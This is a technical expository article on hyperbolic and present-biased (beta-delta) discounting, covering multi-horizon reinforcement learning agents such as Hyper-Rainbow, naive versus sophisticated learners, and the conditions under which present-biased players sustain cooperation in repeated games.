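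An agent with a well-chosen γ can also make the right decision while misjudging the value of its options. With γ = 0.975, the agent picks a best path, but it values a path of 100 steps that pays 10 points at 0.80, when the true value is 1.67. If the only alternative were 1 point after one step, which it values at 0.98, it would wrongly choose the 1 point.

In all of these tests, the hazard does not depend on what the agent does before it dies. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that the hazard can also depend on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. This seems likely in a repeated game, since a player who defects gives the partner a reason to leave.

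### Many horizons helped even without hyperbolic choices

Fedus and colleagues then added ten heads, with a largest γ of 0.99, to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing program at the time. The resulting agent, "Hyper-Rainbow", chooses actions by their hyperbolic value. They tested it on 19 randomly selected Atari games, with three training runs each, and it improved on Rainbow in 14.

Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns over many horizons and acts on the hyperbolic sum. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues trained "Multi-Rainbow", which learns all the heads but acts only on the one with the largest γ. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, with no significant difference between them. The gain seems to come from learning several horizons at once. Reinforcement learning researchers call this an auxiliary task, meaning one the network learns mainly because it improves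 the layers that all its outputs share.

The gain was uneven. In the 60 games for which Fedus and colleagues list scores, Multi-Rainbow has the higher average in 39 and Rainbow in 18, and they tie in three. In Seaquest the score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000, while in Private Eye it fell from about 21,600 to 900. With only three runs per game, chance may explain some of these differences. The extra heads also interfered with prioritized replay, which replays most often the experiences the learner predicted worst. Averaging the prediction errors over all heads chose those experiences poorly, and using the error of the head with the largest γ looked better in preliminary runs.

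These results give no reason to think that hyperbolic discounting itself improves play on Atari games. One would not expect it to, because Atari games have little of the uncertain hazard that justifies hyperbolic discounting.

The ML Anthology index lists the paper by Fedus and colleagues under one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2020, but *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) cites it under another, ICML 2020. The 2019 version reports prioritization runs that were about half finished, with an update to follow, so it is safer to treat it as a preprint.

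### Is the agent naive or sophisticated?

The bootstrapping step determines what a learner expects its later selves to do. Each update to a head's estimate for today's action uses an assumed next action a′, and the choice of a′ determines whose future behaviour the estimate describes.

Fedus and colleagues do not specify which next action each head uses. Their Bellman equation draws the next action, a′, from one policy that all the heads share, and their proof that the weighted sum equals the hyperbolic value also requires a shared policy. But they write that they learn the values by "standard Q-learning", which uses the next action with the highest estimated value. Applying that rule to each head separately would give the heads different next actions.

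For example, an agent with k = 1 can take a payoff now or continue. If it continues, it chooses one step later between 6 points immediately and 10 points after another step. It will then take the 6, because the delay makes the 10 points worth only 5 to it. The table shows how the agent values continuing under each way of choosing a′.

| Next action that the heads assume | Value of continuing | Type of agent |
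|---|---|---|
| The one the whole agent will actually take | 3.00 | Sophisticated |
| The one that looks best from today | 3.33 | Naive |
| Each head's own favourite | 3.69 | Neither |

The sophisticated agent expects to take the 6, which is worth 3 today. The naive agent plans to wait for the 10, worth 3.33 today, but will change its mind. If each head uses the option with the higher value under its own γ, heads with γ below 0.6 use the 6 and the rest use the 10. The sum counts both plans, although the agent can carry out only one. It equals the value of continuing for an agent that would learn its true hazard rate immediately after this action and could plan accordingly.

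The sophisticated and naive agents both accept an offer of 3.5 points now. The agent whose heads each follow their own highest-valued action continues and takes the 6, which is worth only 3 when valued from the start. This agent is more optimistic than a naive player. However, the same training rule produces an exactly naive agent when it is used with the two heads of β–δ discounting. The head with γ = 0 ignores the future, and the other computes values as if all later choices will maximize value at discount factor δ, which is what a naive β–δ player believes.

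The method of Fedus and colleagues is therefore sophisticated if the heads all use the agent's actual next action and learning converges. It is neither naive nor sophisticated if each hyperbolic head runs standard Q-learning on its own. Their experiments can't distinguish these cases, because the agent makes only one decision in Pathworld, so every version gives the same values, and in Atari even switching to exponential discounting to choose actions made no significant difference.

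Kurth-Nelson and Redish's agent is easier to classify. After the whole agent acts, each µAgent updates its value estimates using the state it infers has been reached, regardless of which action its own values favored. Its values therefore come to reflect what the whole agent does. This makes the agent nearly sophisticated, but not fully, because it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their value instead of always taking the best one. It doesn't need insight into its own bias because the experience it learns from already includes its later choices.

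*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers resolute agents, which make a plan at the start and keep to it, alongside naive and sophisticated ones. The updating agent of Schultheis and colleagues behaves resolutely. A learner with many heads could too, if it multiplied each head's weight by γ^s after s steps, as Bayes' rule does when updating its belief about the hazard. The heads would then have to account for elapsed time, because the agent's later choices would depend on it.

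### Learners that anticipate their own choices

β–δ discounting gives a simple recipe for a sophisticated learner. The agent learns the long-run value V(s) of its actual behaviour, using δ alone:

V(s) = r + δV(s′)

The agent learns V with an ordinary Bellman equation and applies β only when choosing an action, by picking the one with the highest r + βδV(s′). It would be naive if it learned V by assuming that its later actions will maximize long-run value. Two programs with the same β and δ can therefore differ in sophistication because of a single term in the training rule.

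A sophisticated learner may have no unique set of values to learn. *Partial Identifiability* proves that, under hyperbolic discounting, two policies can both be sophisticated in the same environment and still have different values. This can happen when two actions are equally good. For example, an agent with a k of 1 is indifferent between 10 points now and 20 points one step later, so a sophisticated policy can choose either. But one step earlier, the two choices are worth 5 and 6.67. The paper restores uniqueness by requiring the agent to choose among equally good actions at random, with equal probabilities.

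In tasks without a last step, a sophisticated learner may also fail to settle on any fixed action. Suppose a task costs 2 points when the agent does it and pays 3 points one period later, and the agent has a β of 0.75 and a δ of 0.95. Doing the task now is worth 0.14. Leaving it for a next self who will do it is worth 0.61, and never doing it is worth 0. If the policy is to do the task, today's self would rather wait for the next one. If the policy is never to do it, today's self would rather do it now. A learner that always switches to the better action goes back and forth between the two policies. (A naive agent simply puts the task off forever, since it always expects to do it next time.)

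The conflict disappears if the agent may randomize. In this example, if the agent does the task with a probability of about 1.4 per cent each period, every self is indifferent between acting and waiting. This is a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, because no self gains by changing only its own action, but the agent waits about 70 periods on average to do a task that every self considers worth doing. *Relaxed Equilibria* studies randomized solutions like this one. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) covers whether equilibria exist and how to compute them by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Entropy regularization gives the agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random, so a slight change in estimated values no longer flips its behaviour completely.

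When a task has a known last step, a designer can avoid the back-and-forth by working backwards. The last self's choice depends on nothing later, so the program fixes it first, then finds the previous self's best response, and so on. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) likewise treats the successive selves as players in a game and trains an agent towards the game's equilibrium.

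### Many time scales in newer agents and in the brain

Researchers are still studying learning over several horizons. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on work by Fedus and colleagues and by Kurth-Nelson and Redish. *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis, uses the generalized hyperbola, whose second parameter controls the agent's sensitivity to delay.

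*Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) keeps one head per discount factor, with separate Bellman targets, but doesn't combine the heads into a hyperbola. To compute the agent's confidence, it takes the highest and lowest estimates that any head gives for an action and, by default, uses their midpoint. If all rewards are positive, the most patient head gives the highest estimate and the least patient head the lowest. The midpoint then discounts rewards by the average of two exponentials, and if the lowest γ is close to 0, this is nearly the β–δ form with a β of one half. A designer can thus introduce present bias into an agent's internal values without intending to.

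Biological evidence supports the idea of learning at several speeds. In temporal-difference models, brief changes in dopamine act as the error signal that corrects value estimates. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats the time horizon of these signals varies across the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from rewards. The averaging of past rewards and the discounting of future ones both became faster from the ventral to the dorsolateral striatum.

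*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* examines one circuit of this kind. If the error signal is the current value multiplied by γ, minus the previous value, and γ is below 1, then a constant value should produce a steady negative error, and a larger constant value should produce a more negative one. During long trains of stimulation, the dopamine response levelled off below zero, and it fell further below zero at higher stimulation frequencies, so the circuit behaves as though its γ is below 1.

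Together, these findings resemble the separate exponential learners that Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed, but they don't establish that the brain combines the learners into one hyperbolic value, or that this combination causes preference reversals. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest one possible test, looking in large data sets for the small differences between a true hyperbola and a sum of finitely many exponentials. Another possible test is to use sequences of rewards, as *Discounting of reward sequences* does to compare rival models of hyperbolic discounting. If the brain adds up the exponential learners' values, a sequence should be worth the sum of its rewards, each discounted by its own delay from the present.

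## How much must a present-biased player value the future to cooperate?

Whether grim trigger can keep a player cooperating depends on one number, the player's future weight W, which is the sum of the player's weights on all later periods divided by its weight on the present one. Two players with the same W respond to grim trigger in the same way, even if their discount curves are very different.

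### The test for grim trigger

In the running prisoner's dilemma, a player that cooperates with a grim-trigger partner gets 3 now and 3 in every later round, which it values at 3 + 3W. If it defects, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + W. Cooperating is at least as good if W is at least 1. For other payoffs, the condition is

W ≥ (one-time gain from defecting) / (loss in each later period)

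Permanent defection costs the punisher nothing to carry out, but a costly punishment would need a further test.

The same condition applies in every round, because a player that resets its discount curve has the same W at every date. A player that meets the condition today can therefore count on its later selves to meet it too. It also does not want to plan to defect later. For a β–δ player, β reduces both the gain and the loss from a future defection, so defecting later looks less attractive than defecting now. Chade and colleagues prove this for any β–δ equilibrium in which deviating never improves the deviator's continuation payoff.

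*Repeated Games with General Discounting* (Obara and Park, 2015) derives the equivalent condition for any discount curve whose weights have a finite sum. It studies games in which players choose from a range of actions, such as firms deciding how much to produce. The paper scales the weights to add up to 1, so the condition limits the present's share of the total weight, 1/(1 + W). In the running game the limit is one half. Obara and Park measure the loss against the worst punishment the players can sustain, which in some games is harsher than the one-round equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma no punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so if a β–δ player does not meet the condition, no strategy can sustain constant mutual cooperation.

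Published conditions for exponential players are special cases of the condition for present-biased players. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales the game so that the payoff is 0 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting against a cooperator and r for mutual cooperation. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation if r is at least 1 − δ. In the running game r is 0.5, so δ must again be at least one half.

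The test extends to larger groups. Suppose each of n people can put 1 point into a common pool, and each point contributed gives every member α points. If one person's failure to contribute makes everyone stop for good, that person gains 1 − α once and loses nα − 1 in each later period. With four people and an α of 0.4, both amounts are 0.6, so W must again be at least 1. With ten people and the same α, the loss rises to 3 per period, so W need only be 0.2, provided that everyone can see who failed to contribute and does then stop.

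The same ratio appears in a game with a known last round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) studies players who must follow grim trigger with the same probability after every history, so they can't plan to defect only at the end. With the running payoffs and no discounting, full cooperation is then an equilibrium in any game of three or more rounds. In a three-round game, 2, 1 and 0 rounds remain after the first, second and third rounds, and their average is 1, the required W. Under the usual equilibrium concepts, cooperation in such a game unravels from the last round.

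### Players with β–δ discounting

A β–δ player's later weights are βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, which add up to

W = βδ/(1 − δ)

An exponential player with discount factor φ has a W of φ/(1 − φ). Setting the two equal gives the effective discount factor that Chade and colleagues define:

φ = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ)

It is below δ whenever β is below 1. The table shows how it falls for a player with a δ of 0.75 in the running game.

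| β | W | Effective discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 3 | 0.75 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.333 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The player cooperates with a β of 0.5, but with a β of 0.3 it defects because the 5 points are available now. It still thinks cooperation is worthwhile from the next round on, since it compares any two future rounds using δ alone.

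A player with a higher δ can be more present-biased and still cooperate. In the running game β must be at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.67 when δ is 0.6 but only 0.11 when δ is 0.9. The β–δ player from the earlier examples, with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.95, has a W of 11.4 and easily meets this condition. Since β multiplies a sum that grows without limit as δ approaches 1, a high enough δ can make up for any fixed bias. *Self-control problems and the folk theorem* (Bernergård, 2019) also measures patience by a sum of discount factors, and extends the folk theorem to present-biased players without assuming a particular discount curve.

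Long-run patience helps much less when the punishment is short. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. A player facing it can defect once, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. The player gains 2 now and loses 3 one period later. With a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.95, it values that loss at only 1.71, so it would defect if it expected to defect only once. Under grim trigger, it values the loss at 22.8. Against tit-for-tat, no δ below 1 can make up for a β below two thirds, because the whole loss arrives in one period, which the player weights by less than β.

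This may explain why *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma* finds, in both theory and simulations, that present bias makes forgiving strategies such as tit-for-tat harder to sustain but has no significant effect on grim trigger. But the grim trigger result can't hold for every δ, because at δ = 0.75, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.3 ends cooperation under that strategy.

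### Hyperbolic players always pass, in theory

The weights of a pure hyperbolic discounter add up to infinity. If k is 1, they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed one half, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. A larger k doesn't change this, because 1/(1 + kt) is at least 1/(1 + k) times 1/t, and the sum of 1/t is infinite.

Cooperating and defecting then both have infinite value, so the player must compare them round by round. A defector gains 2 points at first relative to a cooperator, then loses 2 in every later round. Whatever k is, the discounted losses eventually add up to more than this gain, or any other finite one-time gain, so grim trigger deters defection. This result and the figures below for hyperbolic players and learners are original calculations, not published findings.

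The number of later rounds whose combined weight is needed to outweigh the gain rises steeply with k. It is three when k is 1, 17 when k is 3, and about 14,400 when k is 10. When k is large, the result therefore depends on the player caring about rounds so distant that few real relationships would reach them.

It also disappears if the game has a known, constant chance of ending, as in laboratory experiments. Suppose a player with a k of 1 knows that each round leads to another with probability 0.75. It then weights the round at delay t by 0.75^t/(1 + t), and W is only 0.85, so it defects. It needs a continuation probability of about 0.80 to cooperate, whereas a player with no impatience of its own needs only 0.5.

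When discounting comes entirely from uncertainty about survival, W is the expected number of further rounds. Under Sozou's exponential prior, W is infinite because the player gives some probability to hazards close enough to zero for the relationship to last almost indefinitely. A more confident belief makes W finite. For the "fairly sure" agent from the earlier table, with a mean hazard of 0.25 and a shape n of 4, W is about 4.9. For an agent certain that the hazard is 0.25, W is about 3.5.

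### Learners with a largest γ

A reinforcement learner that approximates the hyperbola with exponentials has a finite W, because it leaves out every γ above some maximum. Suppose k is 1 and the learner spreads its horizons evenly and very finely from 0 up to γ_max. An exponential with discount factor γ has a future weight of γ/(1 − γ), so averaging over the horizons gives

W = (1/γ_max) ∫₀^γ_max γ/(1 − γ) dγ = −ln(1 − γ_max)/γ_max − 1

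| Largest γ | W | Exponential factor with the same W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 0.609 |
| 0.99 | 3.65 | 0.785 |
| 0.999 | 5.91 | 0.855 |
| 0.9999 | 8.21 | 0.891 |

With a γ_max of 0.99, the learner cooperates under the same conditions as an exponential learner with a γ of about 0.785. It is far less patient than an exponential learner with a γ of 0.99, which has a W of 99. Moving γ_max ten times closer to 1 adds only a little over 2 to W, and learning becomes unstable if γ_max gets too close to 1. For the same γ_max, using only a few horizons raises W slightly, because the most patient one makes up more of the total. For example, the ten evenly spaced heads from the earlier comparison, running from 0 to 0.9, have a W of 1.93 rather than 1.56.

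With the cut-off, the result depends on k again. If γ_max is 0.99, a learner fails the test in the running game once k exceeds about 4.3. At a k of 10, W is 0.45 and the learner fails, although a true hyperbolic discounter with the same k would pass. At a k of 0.01, the exponent that Fedus and colleagues list for their Atari agents, W is about 59, so those settings would not prevent cooperation.

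Fedus and colleagues measured how the cut-off, γ_max, affects value estimates in Pathworld. The average error rose from 0.002 with a γ_max of 0.999 to 0.233 with 0.99 and 2.281 with 0.9. Every path in Pathworld ends, so the learner leaves out only a limited amount of the weight on future rewards. In an endless repeated game it leaves out an infinite amount, so a learner that values short tasks accurately may still defect where a true hyperbolic discounter would cooperate.

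### When the partners differ

Chade and colleagues assume that all players share the same β and δ. If they don't, each player has to pass the test with its own W, so one player's patience can't make up for the other's bias. Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, states that with exponential discounting, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if both players' discount factors are above a threshold. If an unbiased player with a δ of 0.75 meets a player with the same δ but a β of 0.3, their W values are 3 and 0.9, and cooperation fails because the second is too low.

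A slightly unequal split can solve this. Suppose mutual cooperation pays the biased player 3.11 and its partner 2.89, while the other payoffs stay the same. The biased player now gains 1.89 by defecting and loses 2.11 in each later round, so it needs a W of only 0.896. Its patient partner needs a W of 1.12 and has a W of 3. The partner gives up 0.11 points a round to sustain cooperation, which still pays it 1.89 more a round than mutual defection.

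Partners can also divide payoffs over time. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023) reports experiments in which people with different discount factors played repeated coordination games, and the more impatient players got the higher payoffs first. Even small differences in discounting significantly reduced coordination failures, apparently because they made it clearer who should go first. The players differed in δ, not β, and coordination games lack the constant temptation to defect found in the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments show that people can use differences in patience to coordinate, but not that present-biased partners would keep to a bargain.

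Cooperation is harder when players don't know each other's discounting. Suppose a player believes that its partner will play grim trigger with probability q and will otherwise always defect. Compared with defecting from the start, a player that cooperates in the first round gains 2W − 2 if the partner cooperates and loses 1 if it doesn't, so cooperating is worthwhile if q is at least 1/(2W − 1). With a δ of 0.75, an unbiased player needs to be only 20 per cent confident that its partner will play grim trigger, while a player with a β of 0.5 needs to be 50 per cent confident. Present bias can thus prevent cooperation between two players who could cooperate if they knew each other's preferences.

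A later paper with the same title as Maor's thesis, *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), studies which beliefs allow cooperation to last. It focuses on grim trigger because the strategy is simple, but gives an example in which another strategy produces cooperation in a wider range of circumstances.

### Shorter periods

A β of 0.3 means little without a period length. If partners who met monthly start to meet weekly, their weekly δ is the fourth root of their monthly δ (counting four weeks to a month). No such rule converts β, which *Four days later in Cincinnati* calls a "one time" discount factor.

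The player with a monthly δ of 0.75 and a β of 0.3 has a W of 0.9. If it instead meets its partner weekly, for a quarter of the stakes each time, the gain from defecting and the loss per period shrink by the same factor, so cooperation still requires W to be at least 1. The weekly δ is about 0.931. If β applies to everything beyond the current week, W rises to 4.0. If the player treats the whole first month as "now", β does not apply to the next three meetings and W is 5.8. The player now cooperates in both cases, because a defector profits for only a week before the punishment starts.

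Obara and Park argue that the standard β–δ model can't properly describe what happens as periods become very short. β would presumably change with the length of the period, and it would be odd for the bias to vanish after a single period of, say, a minute. They instead assume a bias that fades over a fixed stretch of real time and calculate each period's weight from it. The first period's share of the weight then shrinks towards zero as periods get shorter, so W grows without limit.

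In *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation* (Kim 2023), subjects made all their decisions in one laboratory session but received the payoffs from successive rounds at weekly or monthly intervals. Those paid weekly cooperated more, as the test predicts. The online appendix (Kim 2021) reports separate estimates of β and δ for weekly and monthly periods.

Kim also delayed the first payment for some subjects, which should weaken or remove present bias. In the β–δ model, β then reduces both the gain from defecting and the loss that follows, so it cancels out. The player whose W was 0.9 would decide as if W were 3.

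### Why long delays give the wrong estimate

The same cancellation can mislead a researcher who estimates patience from choices between two future dates. Streich and Levy (2007) observe in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice* that political scientists have paid little attention to trade-offs over time beyond applying the standard exponential model. Fitting that model to a β–δ player gives different discount factors depending on the delays the player chose between. The table gives the estimates for the player with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.75.

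| Choice used for the estimate | Estimated factor per period | Predicted W |
|---|---|---|
| Now or one period later | 0.225 | 0.29 |
| Now or three periods later | 0.502 | 1.01 |
| Now or twelve periods later | 0.678 | 2.11 |
| Two successive future periods | 0.750 | 3.00 |
| True effective discount factor | 0.474 | 0.90 |

The player's real W is 0.9, so it defects, but any estimate based on three or more periods predicts cooperation. A long delay spreads the one-time cut over many periods, which makes each period's discount look mild. A choice between two future dates misses the cut entirely. An estimate based on the shortest delay has the opposite error, because it assumes the cut recurs every period. To predict whether a β–δ player will cooperate, a researcher has to estimate β and δ separately, using periods as long as the time between rounds.

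## Which outcomes can players who foresee their own bias sustain?

The test based on W covers only steady cooperation under grim trigger. For patient exponential players, the folk theorem allows many other arrangements, including unequal splits, taking turns and temporary punishments. Chade and colleagues work out which of these remain possible when every player has the same β and δ, foresees its own bias and observes all the others' actions.

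### An equilibrium among a player's selves

A sophisticated player can't bind its later selves, so the natural standard is the Strotz–Pollak equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no self can gain by changing only its current action, whatever has happened before. If φ is the effective discount factor, the prescribed action must satisfy

(1 − φ)π + φc ≥ (1 − φ)π′ + φc′

The left side combines the player's current payoff π and continuation payoff c if it follows the strategy, and the right side combines the same payoffs if it deviates. Dividing both sides by 1 − φ changes the weights to 1 and W, so this condition is the earlier test applied to any strategy and any history.

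Subgame perfection is stricter because it also rules out gains from plans that change the player's actions in several rounds, or only in later ones. Chade and colleagues call their version "sincere" because the player judges every plan by its current preferences. The two concepts can differ for present-biased players, but they coincide for exponential players, because if any plan to deviate benefits an exponential player, some deviation in a single round does too.

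Chade and colleagues show the difference in a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

Both players have a β of 1/3 and a δ of 6/7, so φ is 2/3 and W is 2. In the first two rounds, player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. They swap roles in the third round, then both cooperate in every later round. Player 2 gets 2, 2, −1, 1, 1 and so on. If player 2 cooperates in the second round, when it should defect, mutual cooperation starts immediately and player 2 gets 1 in every round from then on. Any other deviation leads to permanent defection.

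In the second round, player 2 gains one extra point immediately by defecting and loses two points a round later. When that round arrives, it values the loss at 2 × 2/7, or 0.57, so it defects as prescribed. In the first round, both the gain and the loss are still in the future, so β cancels out. Player 2 then compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 2 × 6/7, or 1.71, and would rather cooperate in the second round. Its first-round self values that plan at an average payoff of 1.33, against 1.27 for the prescribed path.

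The first self can't carry out this plan, because the second self makes the choice. No self can gain by changing its own action, so the strategies form a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium. They are not subgame perfect, because the first self would gain from the plan if it could enforce it.

Obara and Park check one action at a time and call the resulting concept agent subgame perfect equilibrium. They report that their set of equilibria stays the same if they also allow deviations over several rounds, provided that every self who takes part strictly gains. But they warn that checking single actions can accept too many equilibria when losses have no limit. Firms could flood a market and lose money in every round, each expecting that if it held back, all of them would produce even more in the next round. A firm would gain by producing nothing from that point on, but not by changing its output in a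 single round. This can happen even with exponential discounting, so Obara and Park cap production. Chade and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each player finitely many actions.

### Why the selves need not disagree

Player 2's selves disagree only because player 1 rewards a deviation. If player 2 deviates by cooperating in the second round, its continuation payoff rises from 5/7 to 1. If player 1 instead responds with permanent defection, the deviation earns player 2 one point and nothing afterwards, so neither self wants to make it. The path of play stays the same because it never includes this deviation.

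Chade and colleagues generalize this repair by proving that any Strotz–Pollak equilibrium with the punishment property is subgame perfect. An equilibrium has this property if deviating never raises the deviator's continuation payoff, so a tempting deviation must offer a gain now and a loss later. As with grim trigger, if the self who faces the choice turns it down, earlier selves would too, because that self gives the present a weight of 1 − φ (1/3 in the example), while earlier selves give that round only 1 − δ (1/7) relative to what follows it.

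The proof applies this reasoning to the last round of a planned deviation. Returning to the prescribed action in that round doesn't hurt the planner, so the planner can drop the deviation there, then in the round before it, and so on until no deviation remains. Plans that deviate forever don't help the planner either, because discounting makes payoffs in distant rounds too small to matter.

Every Strotz–Pollak path can be supported by strategies with the punishment property. Chade and colleagues show that the set of equilibrium payoffs includes its boundary, so each player has a worst equilibrium. The players can follow the original path and, after any deviation, switch to the deviator's worst equilibrium, a device from Abreu's work on players who discount exponentially. No deviation can then improve the deviator's continuation payoff, so the path is also subgame perfect, with the same payoffs.

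A person saving alone has no such remedy, because their savings account responds to a withdrawal in a fixed way, and they can't change that response if it makes today's self and tomorrow's self disagree. In a repeated game, other players respond to a player's choices, and an equilibrium can specify responses that keep the player's selves in agreement. This argument depends on the direction of the bias. If β were above 1, earlier selves would care more about an immediate gain than the deciding self does, and punishing deviations later would no longer guarantee agreement.

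### How to calculate what is possible

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti developed a method for exponential players that describes an equilibrium as a current action plus a promise about future payoffs. The promised payoffs must themselves come from an equilibrium, so the set of equilibrium payoffs is defined in terms of itself. Chade and colleagues adapted this method to β–δ players, who need two sets of weights.

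In the third round of the example, player 2 gets −1 and expects 1 in every later round. When that round arrives, it values this sequence at (1/3)(−1) + (2/3)(1) = 1/3. Defecting would give it 0 then and 0 afterwards, so it cooperates. One round earlier, the same sequence is a continuation payoff, and player 2 values it at (1/7)(−1) + (6/7)(1) = 5/7. Player 2 uses the value 1/3 to decide whether to cooperate in the third round, and 5/7 to decide in the second round how much reaching the third is worth.

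The method first finds the set of continuation payoffs, C. Each member of C must equal (1 − δ) times a round's payoffs plus δ times another member of C, and every player, weighting the present by 1 − φ and the future by φ, must be willing to play that round. In the example, four pairs of payoffs are enough to build the whole path.

| Continuation payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Actions in the round | Payoffs promised afterwards |
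|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Both defect | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | Both cooperate | 1, 1 |
| 8/7, 5/7 | Only player 2 cooperates | 1, 1 |
| 41/49, 44/49 | Only player 1 cooperates | 8/7, 5/7 |

Every promise in the last column appears in the first, so each pair is supported by pairs on the list, and all four belong to C. To find all of C, one can start with the feasible payoffs at or above the minmax payoffs, remove those that the remaining ones can't support, and repeat until no more can be removed.

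The second step finds U, the payoffs of the whole game as the players see them at the start. It uses the same combinations of actions and promises but weights them by 1 − φ and φ. For example, if only player 1 cooperates in the first round and the players then receive the last pair in the table, player 1 values the game at 11/49 and player 2 at 62/49.

Chade and colleagues also let the players observe a common random signal before each round, so they can mix arrangements. With the signal, U contains all of C and can also contain other payoffs. Payoffs in U put more weight on the present, so a bad first round can make the whole game worth less to a player than any continuation payoff. For exponential players, φ equals δ and the two sets are the same.

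### The same future weight can support different outcomes

Under strategies other than grim trigger, two players with the same W can respond differently to an arrangement if its losses and gains are spread unevenly over time.

Suppose that the two players in the last game take turns, so that in each round one cooperates while the other defects. The player whose turn it is to cooperate expects payoffs of −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on. An exponential player with a δ of 1/2 values this sequence at exactly 0, the same as permanent defection, and is just willing to cooperate. A player with a β of 1/6 and a δ of 6/7 also has an effective discount factor of 1/2, but it values the sequence at about −0.38 and refuses. Both players are just willing to cooperate steadily, since their W is 1. But most of the biased player's future weight falls on distant rounds. It gives the next round a weight of only 1/7,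 compared with 1/2 for the exponential player, so the 2 points it will get next round can't make up for losing 1 now.

Chade and colleagues prove more generally that if β falls and δ rises so that φ stays constant, the set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks or stays the same. With a higher δ, a single round has less effect on a continuation payoff, so players' promises and threats are weaker.

To prove this, Chade and colleagues pick a direction, such as "worse for player 2", and look at the most extreme payoff that the more biased players can reach in that direction. This payoff is an average of a current payoff and a promised one. The promised payoff lies in the same set, so it can't be more extreme than the average, and the current payoff must therefore be at least as extreme. Lowering δ gives the current payoff more weight, which moves the average further out or leaves it where it is. Since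 this holds in every direction, the less biased players' set contains the more biased players' set. The proof can't use Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's approach of fixing the current actions and adjusting the promises, because that would wrongly suggest that giving promises more weight must help.

The result means that present-biased players can reach only payoffs that exponential players with a discount factor of φ could also reach. The players with a β of 1/3 and a δ of 6/7 can do no better than exponential players with a δ of 2/3. Both kinds of player give the same total weight to future rounds, but the exponential players give more to each of the next four rounds and less to every round after that.

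### Does less bias always allow more?

Suppose β rises while δ stays the same, so the players become less biased and W increases. If exponential players can use a common random signal, more patience always enlarges their set of equilibrium payoffs. Chade and colleagues prove the same for β–δ players when either β or δ rises, in games where a one-round equilibrium without randomization gives every player their minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma is one of these games, because mutual defection is such an equilibrium.

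In other games the payoff set can shrink. In the second example, player 1 gets 1 in any equilibrium, so only player 2's payoff varies. One equilibrium of the one-round game gives player 2 a payoff of 1, and another gives it 2/11, or about 0.18. One pair of actions gives player 2 −1, but player 2 can switch to another action that earns 0, so its minmax payoff is 0.

When δ is 0.7 and β is 11/21, φ is 0.55. Player 2 accepts a harsh round only if enough good ones follow. Even if refusing led to 0 in every later round, player 2 would accept only for a continuation payoff of at least 0.82. Judged from one round earlier, a harsh round followed by 0.82 is worth 0.27, more than the 0.18 from the poor one-round equilibrium. The harsh round is therefore useless as a threat, and player 2's worst continuation payoff is 0.18.

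The players can still use a harsh round at the start of the game. If player 2 gets −1 in the first round and 1 in every later round, it values the game at −0.45 + 0.55 = 1/10. If it refuses, it gets 0 now and 2/11 afterwards, which is also worth 1/10. Its worst equilibrium payoff is 1/10.

If β rises to 12/21, φ rises to 4/7. The worst continuation payoff is still 2/11, but player 2 gives it more weight, so refusing is now worth 8/77, or about 0.104. No equilibrium can give player 2 less than it gets by refusing, so its worst payoff rises from 1/10 to 8/77 and the set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks. Chade and colleagues work out these two cases. The other rows in the table are original calculations using the same conditions.

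| β | Effective discount factor | Worst continuation payoff for player 2 | Worst equilibrium payoff for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 11/21 (0.524) | 0.550 | 0.182 | 0.100 |
| 12/21 (0.571) | 0.571 | 0.182 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.651 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 0.677 | 0.111 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |

When β is below 11/21, player 2 won't accept a harsh round under any promise the others can make. Between 11/21 and about 0.85, the worst equilibrium payoff rises slowly with β. Above that, the harsh round becomes a usable threat, and the worst payoff falls to the minmax payoff as the bias disappears. The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore shrinks with β only in the middle range, and only slightly.

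The same example shows that a higher δ does not always enlarge the set either. If it did, raising β alone would always enlarge the set too, which the example rules out. This follows because one can raise β while lowering δ to keep φ constant, which never shrinks the set, and then return δ to its old value, which would enlarge it.

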